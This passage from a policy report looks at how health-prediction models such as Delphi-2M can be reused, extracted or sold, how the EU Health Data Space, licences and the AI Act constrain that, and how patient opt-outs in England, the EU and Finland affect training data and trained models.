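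The developers released Delphi's parts on different terms. Gerstung Lab's GitHub page, *Delphi*, offers the code under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the distribution of modified versions. It also supplies a small dataset of artificial patient histories. Researchers who want the real records have to apply to UK Biobank.

Delphi-2M's trained weights are not on the page. UK Biobank's data access rules cover them too, according to The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*. Diagnostics World News (2025) reports that this was a privacy precaution, although Fitzgerald, one of the developers, found it "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify participants from the derived data. The rules also give UK Biobank some control over how the weights are used. It can refuse an applicant or ban an institution that misuses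 them, as it banned four Chinese hospitals after the Xianyu listings.

### Four routes to a new use

A buyer of the stroke model could fine-tune it, which means training it further on other data to do a different task. For example, an insurer with claims from 20,000 customers might turn it into a predictor of long-term sick leave. Those claims would be too little data to train a good model from scratch, but the stroke model already contains much of what the insurer needs.

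A model can sometimes be useful elsewhere without further training. Shmatko and colleagues moved Delphi-2M's weights to Denmark unchanged and tested them on national registry data, which lacked lifestyle information. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank data; guessing would score 0.5. The researchers also expect adding prescriptions, blood tests and other types of data to be relatively simple.

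Control of the model can also change when the company that owns it is sold. If an insurer buys the stroke company's shares, the permit holder is legally still the same company. EHDS users must tell the access body when the list of people with access changes, but the regulation does not require them to report a new owner. The philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier warn in their 2024 preprint *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that harmful reuse may come years later, through companies that emerge from mergers or acquisitions.

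Someone who can only query a model can still train another one on its answers. A customer could send the stroke model a million invented patients, record the risks it returns, and use them as training data without copying the model's weights. A related method worked well with Delphi-2M. Its developers trained a new model only on artificial histories that Delphi-2M had generated. On real people, the new model had an average AUC of 0.74, which was 0.03 below the original.

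Shmatko and colleagues suggest that developers might protect privacy by sharing artificial histories instead of real ones. But somebody with enough of those histories can get most of the model's value without its weights or the real records. The operator of a query service would probably notice a million queries from one GP practice, but it would have no such warning if it had published the artificial histories.

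The remaining route is to rebuild a model from its published description. Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, rebuilt Delphi-2M this way and made their version run in a web browser. They had the published article, the public code and artificial data, with 7,144 patients for training and 7,144 for validation. They did not have UK Biobank records or the original model's weights.

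The team started from the public code, although the abstract describes relying only on the original report's documentation. The discussion makes clear that they trained their version entirely on artificial data and that it does not match the original's performance, but they do not report how far it falls short. Another passage mentions converting the "pre-trained Delphi 2M model", which suggests that they used the original model.

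The team ran the public training script, converted the trained model to ONNX, an open file format, and wrote a JavaScript program to run it. A user enters past diagnoses and the age at each one, and this medical history never leaves the device. For every possible next event, the program draws a random waiting time, which tends to be shorter for more likely events. It adds the event with the shortest wait to the history and repeats until the simulated person dies or reaches 85.

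The project reproduced the method but not what the original model had learned from 402,799 people. An insurer with a million customers' claims could train a model on its own data, using its own version of the code. This would not break any promise to UK Biobank's participants, because none of their records would have gone into the model. An access body can do little to prevent this, and probably shouldn't try, since the EHDS requires users to publish their results.

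To run a model in the browser, each visitor has to download a copy of its weights. This hardly matters for a model trained on artificial data, but Duarte and colleagues expect future versions to use the full real dataset. If somebody published those weights in the same way, patients could use the model without sending their details to anyone, but the developer could not log or limit queries, or switch the model off.

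### What the EHDS can do to the permit holder

The EHDS reaches further than general data protection law because its definition of "electronic health data", in the official text on EUR-Lex, includes anonymised data. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues point out that companies which have been using anonymised European data outside data protection law will need a permit to get it through the EHDS. They may then process the data only for the purposes in the permit, and the bans on using it to set premiums or select job applicants also apply.

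The regulation leaves open whether a model's weights count as health data. If they do, the user's duties continue outside the secure environment, but if they are just software, the purpose restriction may not apply. A company could hardly call its weights anonymised health data to export them and then call them software to sell them to an insurer. An access body should make the company accept in its permit that the weights are anonymised health data.

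These duties bind health data users. Inside Privacy's *The European Health Data Space from the health data users' perspective* describes them as people and organisations that have obtained a permit. A hospital, insurer or software company that later buys the model is not a user. The ban on sharing data with third parties doesn't bind these buyers either, because it covers users only while they are processing data inside the secure environment.

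The access body can act against the user itself by revoking its permit and excluding the company from all EHDS data for up to five years. It must first give the company up to four weeks to respond. It then notifies the other access bodies, so a company excluded in one country would struggle to reapply unnoticed in another.

The access body can also impose fines. For processing data outside the permit, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for prohibited uses, taking personal data out of the environment, trying to identify patients, or ignoring an enforcement measure. If the stroke company has a turnover of €30 million, 4% is €1.2 million, so the limit is €20 million.

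The recitals borrow the concept of an "undertaking" from competition law, where it can mean a whole corporate group. The limit on the prevention company's fine could therefore depend on the turnover of the life insurance group that owns it. If that turnover were €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €2 billion, which is a serious deterrent even though the parent company holds no permit.

Excluding a company from further data access is less reliable, because the effect depends on whether the company still needs data. Exclusion would cut off the supply of a developer that updates its model every year, but would have very little effect on one that has finished training and sold the model. Revoking a permit that has already expired would achieve nothing.

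Detection is the weakest part of enforcement. The access body can demand information from users and data holders, but not from the companies that buy their models, and its audits cover the secure environment. People whose interests have been harmed can complain to the access body or claim compensation, but a woman who receives a high insurance quote does not know which model produced it or which permit the model was developed under.

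The access body could write some of the missing duties into the permit as conditions. It could require the company to report every licensee once a year, announce a change of ownership in advance, and seek approval before anyone adapts the model to another task. Failing to report would then breach the permit, and that would be easier to prove than misuse by a customer. The Commission does not have to publish guidelines on enforcement measures until March 2032, three years after the rules on permits start to apply.

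### Sending a model outside the EU

From March 2027 the EHDS also restricts some transfers of anonymised health data to other countries. It treats the data as highly sensitive if someone might one day identify people by means that are not reasonably likely to be used today, for example because a disease is rare or the technology is improving. The Commission may then attach conditions under another EU law, the Data Governance Act. According to Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues, these could include limits on reuse abroad and, in exceptional cases, a ban on the transfer.

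This would suit trained models, but the rule concerns data that an access body makes available to a user abroad. It doesn't obviously cover a European company that sells its model to a foreign insurer, because the insurer is not a user and the access body sends it no data.

A neighbouring article is more promising because it requires users themselves to take all reasonable measures, including contracts, to prevent transfers of anonymised health data that would conflict with EU or national law. However, its title refers to access by foreign governments, so a company would probably argue that it does not cover ordinary sales. It also applies only if the model's weights count as health data.

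Foreign companies can apply for permits only if the Commission has recognised their country as giving EU applicants comparable access, according to the non-binding *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on international and third country access* from the TEHDAS2 project (Cascini, Valenzano and colleagues, 2026). Recognition applies to whole countries, so a trustworthy university in an unrecognised country cannot apply on its own. Fuller participation, with a connection to the EU's network, becomes possible only in 2035.

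Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues think recognition of the United States is unlikely soon, and suggest that American companies work with European partners or set up subsidiaries in the EU. The subsidiary would hold the permit and bear the duties. If it trained a model and passed the anonymous weights to its parent in California, the access body could still fine the subsidiary, but the parent would have the model without ever having applied for a permit.

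Cascini and colleagues concede that sanctions may deter less when the offender is outside the EU. Several of the national authorities and legal experts they surveyed also had difficulty telling anonymised data from personal data in practice. A customs officer or regulator would find it harder still to make that distinction in a file of model weights.

### Licence terms

A licence can bind buyers whom the EHDS does not reach. The stroke company could let GP practices use the model only for patient care, forbid retraining and resale, and ban the use of the model's answers to train another model. It could also require any buyer of a practice to accept the same terms. The company would be the most likely to notice a breach, through its software logs, and could sue the practice.

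Licence restrictions work only if the company wants to enforce them. It may not want to sue a paying customer, and if it decides to sell to an insurer itself, it can write a different licence. The access body therefore needs its own right to enforce the restrictions. Where contract law allows, a permit could require every licence to include a clause giving the access body that right.

Contracts also bind only those who agree to them. Someone who receives a leaked copy has not agreed to the contract, so the company would have to rely on trade secret law or copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Similarly, the licence for Delphi-2M's code forbids an insurer to use that code commercially, but copyright does not protect the method described in the article, so the insurer's programmers could write their own version.

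### Registration under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how people use them. Its high-risk category includes systems that set prices or assess risk for life and health insurance, systems that select job applicants, and AI in many medical devices. An insurer that turned a stroke model for doctors into a pricing tool would become its provider, the party responsible for meeting the Act's requirements.

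Providers of high-risk systems must document each system's intended purpose and the origin of its training data. If the data was personal, their data governance must also cover the original purpose of its collection. Providers must register insurance and hiring systems in an EU database before putting them on the market, and most entries are public. Medical devices have a separate register.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for uses such as insurance and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On either timetable, the duties will apply before the first EHDS permit is issued. Separate documentation duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, but a model that only predicts disease probably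 falls outside them.

A journalist could find the insurer's system in the database, and a national market surveillance authority could demand the documents and fine the insurer for missing or false ones. But the AI Act would give neither of them grounds to object to the reuse itself. If the insurer accurately recorded that the model was trained on hospital records collected for care, and met the other requirements, the Act would allow it to use the model to set premiums.

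Still, the documents could give an access body the evidence it lacks. The EHDS requires access bodies to cooperate with the authorities responsible for the AI Act where relevant. If they shared information, an access body could learn that a model developed under one of its permits was being used in an insurance product, and then take action against the company that sold it.

### A purpose attached to the model

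Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to restrict the model itself. Under their proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A developer would have to state the model's purpose, such as medical care, and that purpose would bind everyone who later obtained the model, even if they had signed nothing.

Their main example is a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from patients' voices. The patients volunteer, and both the data and the model are anonymous. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings from its telephone hotline. Data protection law applies to the callers, but in practice they have to consent if they want insurance. The insurer might also build the model into a larger scoring system that never displays or stores a diagnosis.

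They also warn that an employer could run the same model on recorded job interviews and reject applicants who sounded depressed. The applicants would face a risk created by other people's medical data and would have no rights over that data because it wasn't theirs.

The proposal would also cover anonymised datasets. Anyone who trained a model would have to prove what purpose the data was first collected for, and keep to it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say the danger is real because UK Biobank shared anonymised data with insurance companies. The EHDS already limits what its users may do with anonymised data, but it doesn't impose this duty on someone who obtains the data from a user.

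General-purpose models are hard to limit by purpose. Foresight was useful because it could predict almost everything, so restricting it to a narrow purpose would remove the reason for building it. Even a purpose as broad as "medical care" would exclude insurance pricing and hiring, but it would leave harder cases open. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that models like Delphi-2M could inform insurers and policymakers by forecasting how much illness a region will have. That is a reasonable use of group totals, but the model makes its predictions for individuals, and an insurer could look at those instead.

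Hospitals collect most health records for treatment, so a strict reading of the wording would forbid models for health policy or drug safety that the EHDS deliberately allows. For a model trained under a permit, it would make more sense to attach the purpose stated in the permit.

It is harder to prove that the insurer's model was derived from the stroke model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a model trained only on the original's answers may share none of them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose making the developer account for the data, so that a regulator does not have to trace the model's origins. This would work if the company keeps honest records. If it doesn't, the artificial patients that staff can add to test an attack might also help identify a derived model, provided it still reacts to them. That reaction would probably weaken with further training, and it might not survive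 at all in a model trained on answers about other patients.

Researchers could reasonably object that they would have to trace the purposes of old datasets, and that unplanned discoveries, such as the stroke model's ability to predict dementia, could become unlawful to use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the rule would help research by protecting its results from abuse, and they would register only models with a potential for high-risk reuse. Their reply is more convincing if changing a purpose is as quick as making a minor amendment to a Findata permit.

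A European law would have little effect on a company elsewhere that had no business in the EU. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also complain that regulators enforce existing data protection law badly. But their rule would apply to the seller before it transferred the model, and a buyer with European customers would also have something to lose. The rule would be most useful against ordinary companies that buy models openly and have lawyers review the terms.

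### An insurer buys the stroke model

In 2032 the stroke company sells a copy of its model to a life insurer outside the EU, which uses the model to set premiums for customers in its own country. The access body had approved the model as anonymous, and the permit gives its purpose only as developing a stroke predictor for GP practices. The table compares this sale with one to an insurer in another EU country, assuming that neither insurer holds a permit.

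| Rule | Insurer in another EU country | Insurer outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Covers the customers' details, but not the anonymous model | Does not apply if all the customers are outside the EU |
| EHDS duties of the stroke company | Continue if the weights count as health data | The same, possibly with transfer restrictions |
| EHDS duties of the insurer | None | None |
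| Licence | Binds the insurer to whatever it agreed | The same, though the company may have to sue abroad |
| AI Act | The insurer must document and register the system | Does not apply if nobody uses the results in the EU |

The access body's best target in both cases is the stroke company. If the company planned the sale while training the model, it used the records for a prohibited purpose and could face the higher fine. Emails or a draft contract might prove this. If the insurer first contacted the company a year after the export, the company would argue that it had trained the model for GPs, as promised, and that the permit did not mention sales. The access body would then need to persuade a court that the model's weights are still health data.

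A condition against supplying the model to insurers would make the case much simpler, because the access body would only have to prove that the company had supplied it. The access body could then fine the company, deny it further data and order it to end the licence. The insurer would have to stop using the model if its contract allowed for this, but could otherwise keep its copy.

The foreign customers would depend on their own country's law. If it forbids insurers to price policies on predicted illness, the regulator can stop the insurer without knowing that the model was trained on European hospital records. If it allows the practice, the customers have no remedy under the EHDS against the insurer, and few of them would learn that the model was developed under another country's permit for a GP tool.

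## Opt-outs: what a patient's refusal does and does not stop

Permit conditions and licences restrict companies. Patients have one tool, the opt-out, which works mainly before training begins. England has two opt-outs, the EHDS will introduce one in every member state, and Finland has so far relied on general data protection law.

### England's two opt-outs

According to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*, a "type 1" opt-out stops information from leaving a GP practice for purposes other than the patient's direct care. Patients register it with their practice. The national data opt-out, which they can register online, stops confidential information held across the English health service from being used for research and planning.

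The GP-level opt-out is stronger than the national opt-out, which a patient's consent overrides. If a patient has registered a GP-level opt-out, NHS England does not collect her GP record for the pandemic dataset, even if she later joins a study and agrees to share her record. Under the Directions of February 2026, NHS England passes GP data to approved studies for participants who consented, but it cannot pass on a record it never collected, as its *GP Data for Consented Research Service* explains.

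The national opt-out applies only to data that could identify a patient and includes information about their health or care. According to NHS England's *Patient data and confidential patient information*, it does not apply to data anonymised in line with the ICO's code of practice, which can include de-identified records of individual people. An AI developer may therefore receive the coded medical history of someone who has opted out.

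The effect of an opt-out varies between datasets. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a government database of GP records for research, receives no new data on patients who register either opt-out, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The GP-level opt-out applied to the pandemic dataset, but the national one did not, according to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). The campaign group counted 3.46 million national opt-outs in March 2025 and 2 million GP-level ones, so at least 1.4 million people had only the national kind. Many of their histories were presumably in the data used to train Foresight.

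In February 2026 the health department told a public panel that whether the national opt-out covers pseudonymised data depends on the ICO's guidance, according to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes* (2026). Patients therefore cannot tell what they are refusing. In May, Understanding Patient Data (2026), which studies public attitudes to health data, noted that the government is reviewing the opt-out. medConfidential (2026) expects the Health Bill now before Parliament to weaken the opt-out. The UK government replies that the bill creates no new legal gateway for research or planning.

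### The European right

Article 71 of the European Union's EHDS regulation lets people opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and reverse that choice later. The Commission's original proposal had no such right. The European Parliament and some member states insisted on it, according to Inside Privacy.

The right closes most of the English gap. Once somebody has opted out, access bodies may not supply their data under later permits, even in anonymous form, if their records can still be found in the dataset. In practice, this means removing those records before anonymising the rest.

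Member states may make exceptions to the opt-out in national law. The applicant must be a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation working on its behalf. It must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research of important public interest, and be unable to get equivalent data in time by other means. The stroke company could not use an exception to develop its own product, but it might be able to if a health ministry commissioned it to build the same model for a national screening programme. It would have to justify using the exception in its application, and the access body would have to check the justification.

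An opt-out also does not affect permits that an access body has already issued. Suppose the stroke company receives its permit in July 2029 and a patient opts out in August. The company may still receive her record, even if the hospital has not yet delivered it. With the longest permit and extension, the company could keep using it until 2049. To prevent this, she would have had to opt out before the access body issued the permit. She might not have known about the project by then, because access bodies must publish information about secondary use but need not tell each person about each project, as Li (2026) points out.

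An opt-out also applies only in the country where the patient makes it. A Belgian who opts out at home and then has an operation in Spain would have to opt out there too. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) accept in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, written for the TEHDAS2 project, that their advice cannot remove this problem. They add that states may offer more options than a single yes or no, so a state could perhaps let people refuse AI training while allowing other research. Data protection authorities, not access bodies, will enforce the opt-out, and their fines can be as high as those under general data protection law.

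### Finland

The Finnish Act has no equivalent opt-out. Finns can do little more than use the right to object in the EU's general data protection law, and Findata leaves objectors out of the datasets it assembles. That right is narrower than the one in the EHDS because it requires grounds relating to the person's particular situation, and an organisation doing research may override an objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest.

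The 2026 reform may have made objecting harder. Applicants can now ask each data holder separately, and an objection sent to Findata will not necessarily reach a hospital that grants its own permit. Finland will have to offer the full opt-out when the EHDS rules on secondary use start to apply in March 2029.

### How many people refuse

In England, 5.62% of patients had a national opt-out on 31 May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. That is roughly 3.5 million people. Published totals are sometimes higher because opt-outs stay on the system after patients die, but NHS England excludes dead patients from the rate.

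| Date | Share opted out | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.2% | Protests against care.data, a planned national database |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | The government had announced a new collection of GP records |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | Campaigners had urged patients to opt out |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% | The collection was on hold |
| November 2024 | 5.40% | A year earlier, Palantir had won a large NHS contract |
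| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% | Palantir and UK Biobank were in the news |

By far the largest jump came in 2021. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.34 million new opt-outs in a single month that year. Almost none of these people seem to have opted back in since, although the government never started the data collection they were protesting against.

The 2026 rise is much smaller. Palantir, an American technology company, supplies the Federated Data Platform, which links data across the NHS for care and planning. In August the health minister James Frith told MPs in a letter that about 60,000 people had opted out in four months, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. That is about 0.1% of the population. Frith attributed the rise to media interest and worried that mistrust of Palantir would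 make people less willing to share data. He also wrote that the opt-out rate before 2021 was below 1%, but the official figures that Tazare and colleagues used show 2.77%.

Patients who opt out because they distrust Palantir may not keep their records off its NHS data platform. The national opt-out does not currently apply to the platform's products, mostly because they use the data for direct care, according to an answer in the UK Parliament. These patients' records therefore stay on the platform but are removed from research datasets unconnected to Palantir. Another 44,000 people had objected to the platform under data protection law by September, according to Stanciuc's *Palantir NHS data platform* (2026). The right to object is separate from the opt-out, and the health department says its reform of the opt-out will not affect that right. In November the government confirmed that Palantir's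 contract would run until March 2029, according to Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026).

Surveys suggested that many more people would opt out. The campaign group Foxglove cites a YouGov poll in which 48% of adults in England who had not opted out said they were likely to if a private company ran the platform. Most have not, perhaps because many believe they already have. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of May 2026, 27% of respondents thought they had opted out, almost five times the official rate. Another 36% did not know they could.

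### When the model already exists

If the woman with the clotting disorder opts out in 2032, two years after the stroke company trained its model on her record, the model's weights stay the same under both the EHDS and the English system. Under the EHDS, the company's permit is also unaffected. In England, the health service removes a patient's full record before each release to which the national opt-out applies, so the next year's extract would not include her.

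In 2021 the health secretary promised not to start the new GP collection until NHS Digital could delete the data of patients who opted out after their data had been uploaded. Deleting a patient's row from a database is straightforward, but a trained model has no such row to delete, because training spreads the effect of each record over many weights that other patients' records also shape.

The only sure remedy is to train a new model from scratch without her data. Retraining after every request would be impossible in a country the size of England. In the four months that Frith described, about 500 people opted out each day, so another 2,000 would opt out during a four-day training run like Foresight's. But a developer could collect requests and retrain every three months, which for a model like Foresight would take 16 days of computing a year on eight chips.

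Computing is a small part of the cost of retraining a stroke-prediction model without one patient's records. The access body has to check each new version before it leaves the secure environment, the company has to test its accuracy again, and every clinic has to replace its copy. The company also needs the original records, which an EHDS access body deletes within six months of the permit's expiry. After that, nobody can retrain the model to exclude her.

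Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by splitting the patients into, say, ten groups, training a separate model on each and averaging the predictions. If one person opts out, only one of the ten models needs retraining. But if 500 people opt out each day, they will be spread over all ten groups, so every model will need retraining. Splitting the data also reduces accuracy, since a disease with 500 cases in the full data has only about 50 in each group.

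Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. In a simple version, the developer runs a few training steps in reverse to increase the model's error on her record, while training normally on other patients to keep the model accurate. This might take minutes instead of days, but it is hard to know when to stop. If a model trained without her would put her stroke risk at 3%, unlearning should bring the prediction down from 35% to about 3%. A prediction of 0.01% would be so odd that it would suggest the company had used her record and then tried to remove it.

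Unlearning may also hide information instead of removing it. In language models, further training on related text can bring back material that seemed gone. A buyer who fine-tunes the stroke model might bring the information back by accident.

Checking the result is harder still. A good test would measure whether an attacker could tell the altered model from models trained without her record. The developer would have to train at least one such model, and usually many, which takes more computing than the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. If the model is small, the company might as well release the retrained version, but for a large one it would have to rely on weaker tests. If staff had planted artificial patients before training, they could ask the company to unlearn them and see whether an attack still finds them. This would show whether the method generally works, though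 real patients with unusual records might be harder to remove.

The patient cannot check for herself whether the company trained the new version of the model without her record, and an outsider cannot tell from the model's weights which records influenced it. The best evidence would be a log from the secure environment showing that the operator removed her record from the dataset before the company trained the new version on it. This favours full retraining inside the environment over unlearning on the company's servers.

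Both remedies create a further risk if the old version is still available. An attacker with both versions can compare their predictions for the clotting patient, much as if they had trained one reference model with her record and another without it. NHS Digital forbids data users from comparing successive releases to identify people who opted out. No one can enforce such a rule against someone who has downloaded two versions of a model.

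If the company trained the model with strong differential privacy, removing a patient's data would barely change it, so she would lose little privacy by staying in. She might still object because she doesn't want to help the company build a product, however small her contribution.

An access body could avoid some of these difficulties by applying the latest opt-outs on the day training starts instead of the day it issues the permit. It could also require the company to use an up-to-date opt-out list each time it trains a new version. The EHDS requires neither, but an access body could write both into the permit.

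### What research loses

Missing records matter most when the people who opt out differ from everyone else. Suppose 5% of a million people opt out, and a disease affects 2% of them but only 1% of the rest. That makes 1,000 cases among the 50,000 who opted out and 9,500 among the other 950,000. The true rate is 1.05%, but the rate in the remaining data is 1.00%. A health service that planned for 1.00% would expect 500 patients too few. A developer would lose almost a tenth of the cases, although only a twentieth of people opted out. If 20% opted out, the true rate would be 1.20%, and the rate in the data would still be 1.00%.

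Tazare and colleagues used public statistics to study who uses the national opt-out in England. At the end of June 2021, the opt-out rate was 5.53% for women and 4.41% for men. It was highest among people in their thirties (6.37%) and lowest among children under ten (1.38%). Local rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to how poor an area was. A dataset that applies the opt-out could be missing about one in nine patients in Oldham.

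They could not measure how far this biases research, because researchers may not see the records that would show it. Instead they worked through a hypothetical study of ten million adults, in which a rare cancer had become 22% more common. The chance of detecting the increase was 80% with everyone's data, 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and 71% if 20% did. At the present English opt-out rate, the effect of the smaller sample alone is modest.

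The bias that opt-outs introduce can be worse than the loss of data, because collecting more data does not remove it. Suppose anxiety has no effect on a cancer that 1% of people have. Of those with neither condition, 5% opt out, compared with 10% of those with one condition and 20% of those with both. Among the people who remain, the cancer rate is about 0.89% for those with anxiety and 0.95% for the others, so anxiety seems to protect against cancer. A model trained on this data could learn the same false pattern and slightly underestimate anxious patients' cancer risk.

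medConfidential argues that the damage is always hypothetical. In its account, the people running England's cancer registry warned that the national opt-out would ruin their data, and it did not. If GP-level opt-outs had distorted the pandemic dataset, the group says, researchers would have announced it loudly. This is a good argument about numbers, since analysts would notice a dataset that had become too small. It is weaker on bias, which leaves no trace in the records that remain. Researchers could settle more of the question if the NHS published anonymous totals showing how opt-out rates vary by diagnosis, ethnicity and age together.

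### Choice, representative data and consent

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Cohort 3* (2025) describes a public deliberation that the agency ran for NHS England and the health department. Many participants saw choice over their data as a fundamental right, however secure the data was. Some transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse feared that even de-identified data could be used against them, and others wanted to express disapproval of certain uses. Better security can only partly address the fear of misuse, and it doesn't address disapproval of the use itself. medConfidential also argues that researchers who use only the data of people who want it used have nothing to hide from everyone else. The opt-out can also protect the patients whom models expose most, such as people with very rare disorders, who can decide that the risk is too high if they know they have the choice.

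The opposing argument is that an opt-out also affects other people. If many people with HIV refuse, a model will predict badly for everyone with HIV, including those who agreed to share their records. Those who refuse still benefit from treatments developed with other people's data. About a quarter of the participants who deliberated longest concluded that nobody should be able to opt out, because free care involves a "social contract" with the NHS. When the EU was considering an opt-out, representatives of the health and pharmaceutical industries warned of "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. The argument is strongest for public health and research on rare diseases, where there may be no other source of data. It is weaker for a commercial product that becomes only slightly more accurate with more records.

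Most participants preferred an opt-out to a system in which researchers must ask patients first, and 77% of those who deliberated longest would have ended the opt-out for planning NHS services. But they wanted to keep it for research, partly because private companies take part. On that view, people should be able to refuse uses like the stroke company's project.

Supporters of consent in advance can reply that silence is not agreement. More than half of respondents in the May 2026 survey either did not know they could opt out or were unsure, so their records are in the data without their having made a decision. Consent also gives a developer a clear list of who agreed and, ideally, to what. But volunteers differ from other people, which is why consent was ruled out for Foresight. If 40% of people agreed, and a disease affected 0.8% of them and 1.2% of the others, the rate in the data would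 be 0.8% when the true rate was 1.04%, an error about five times as large as the one in the opt-out example.

England's opt-out rate depends partly on whether GP practices ask patients about it. medConfidential found that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of all GP-level opt-outs in England, and that practices with high rates generally seem to ask new patients directly. It does not fully know why these rates are so high, and some of the practices use only the national registration form, which omits the question. If every practice asked, far more people would probably refuse and researchers would lose more data, but those who remained would have decided to take part.
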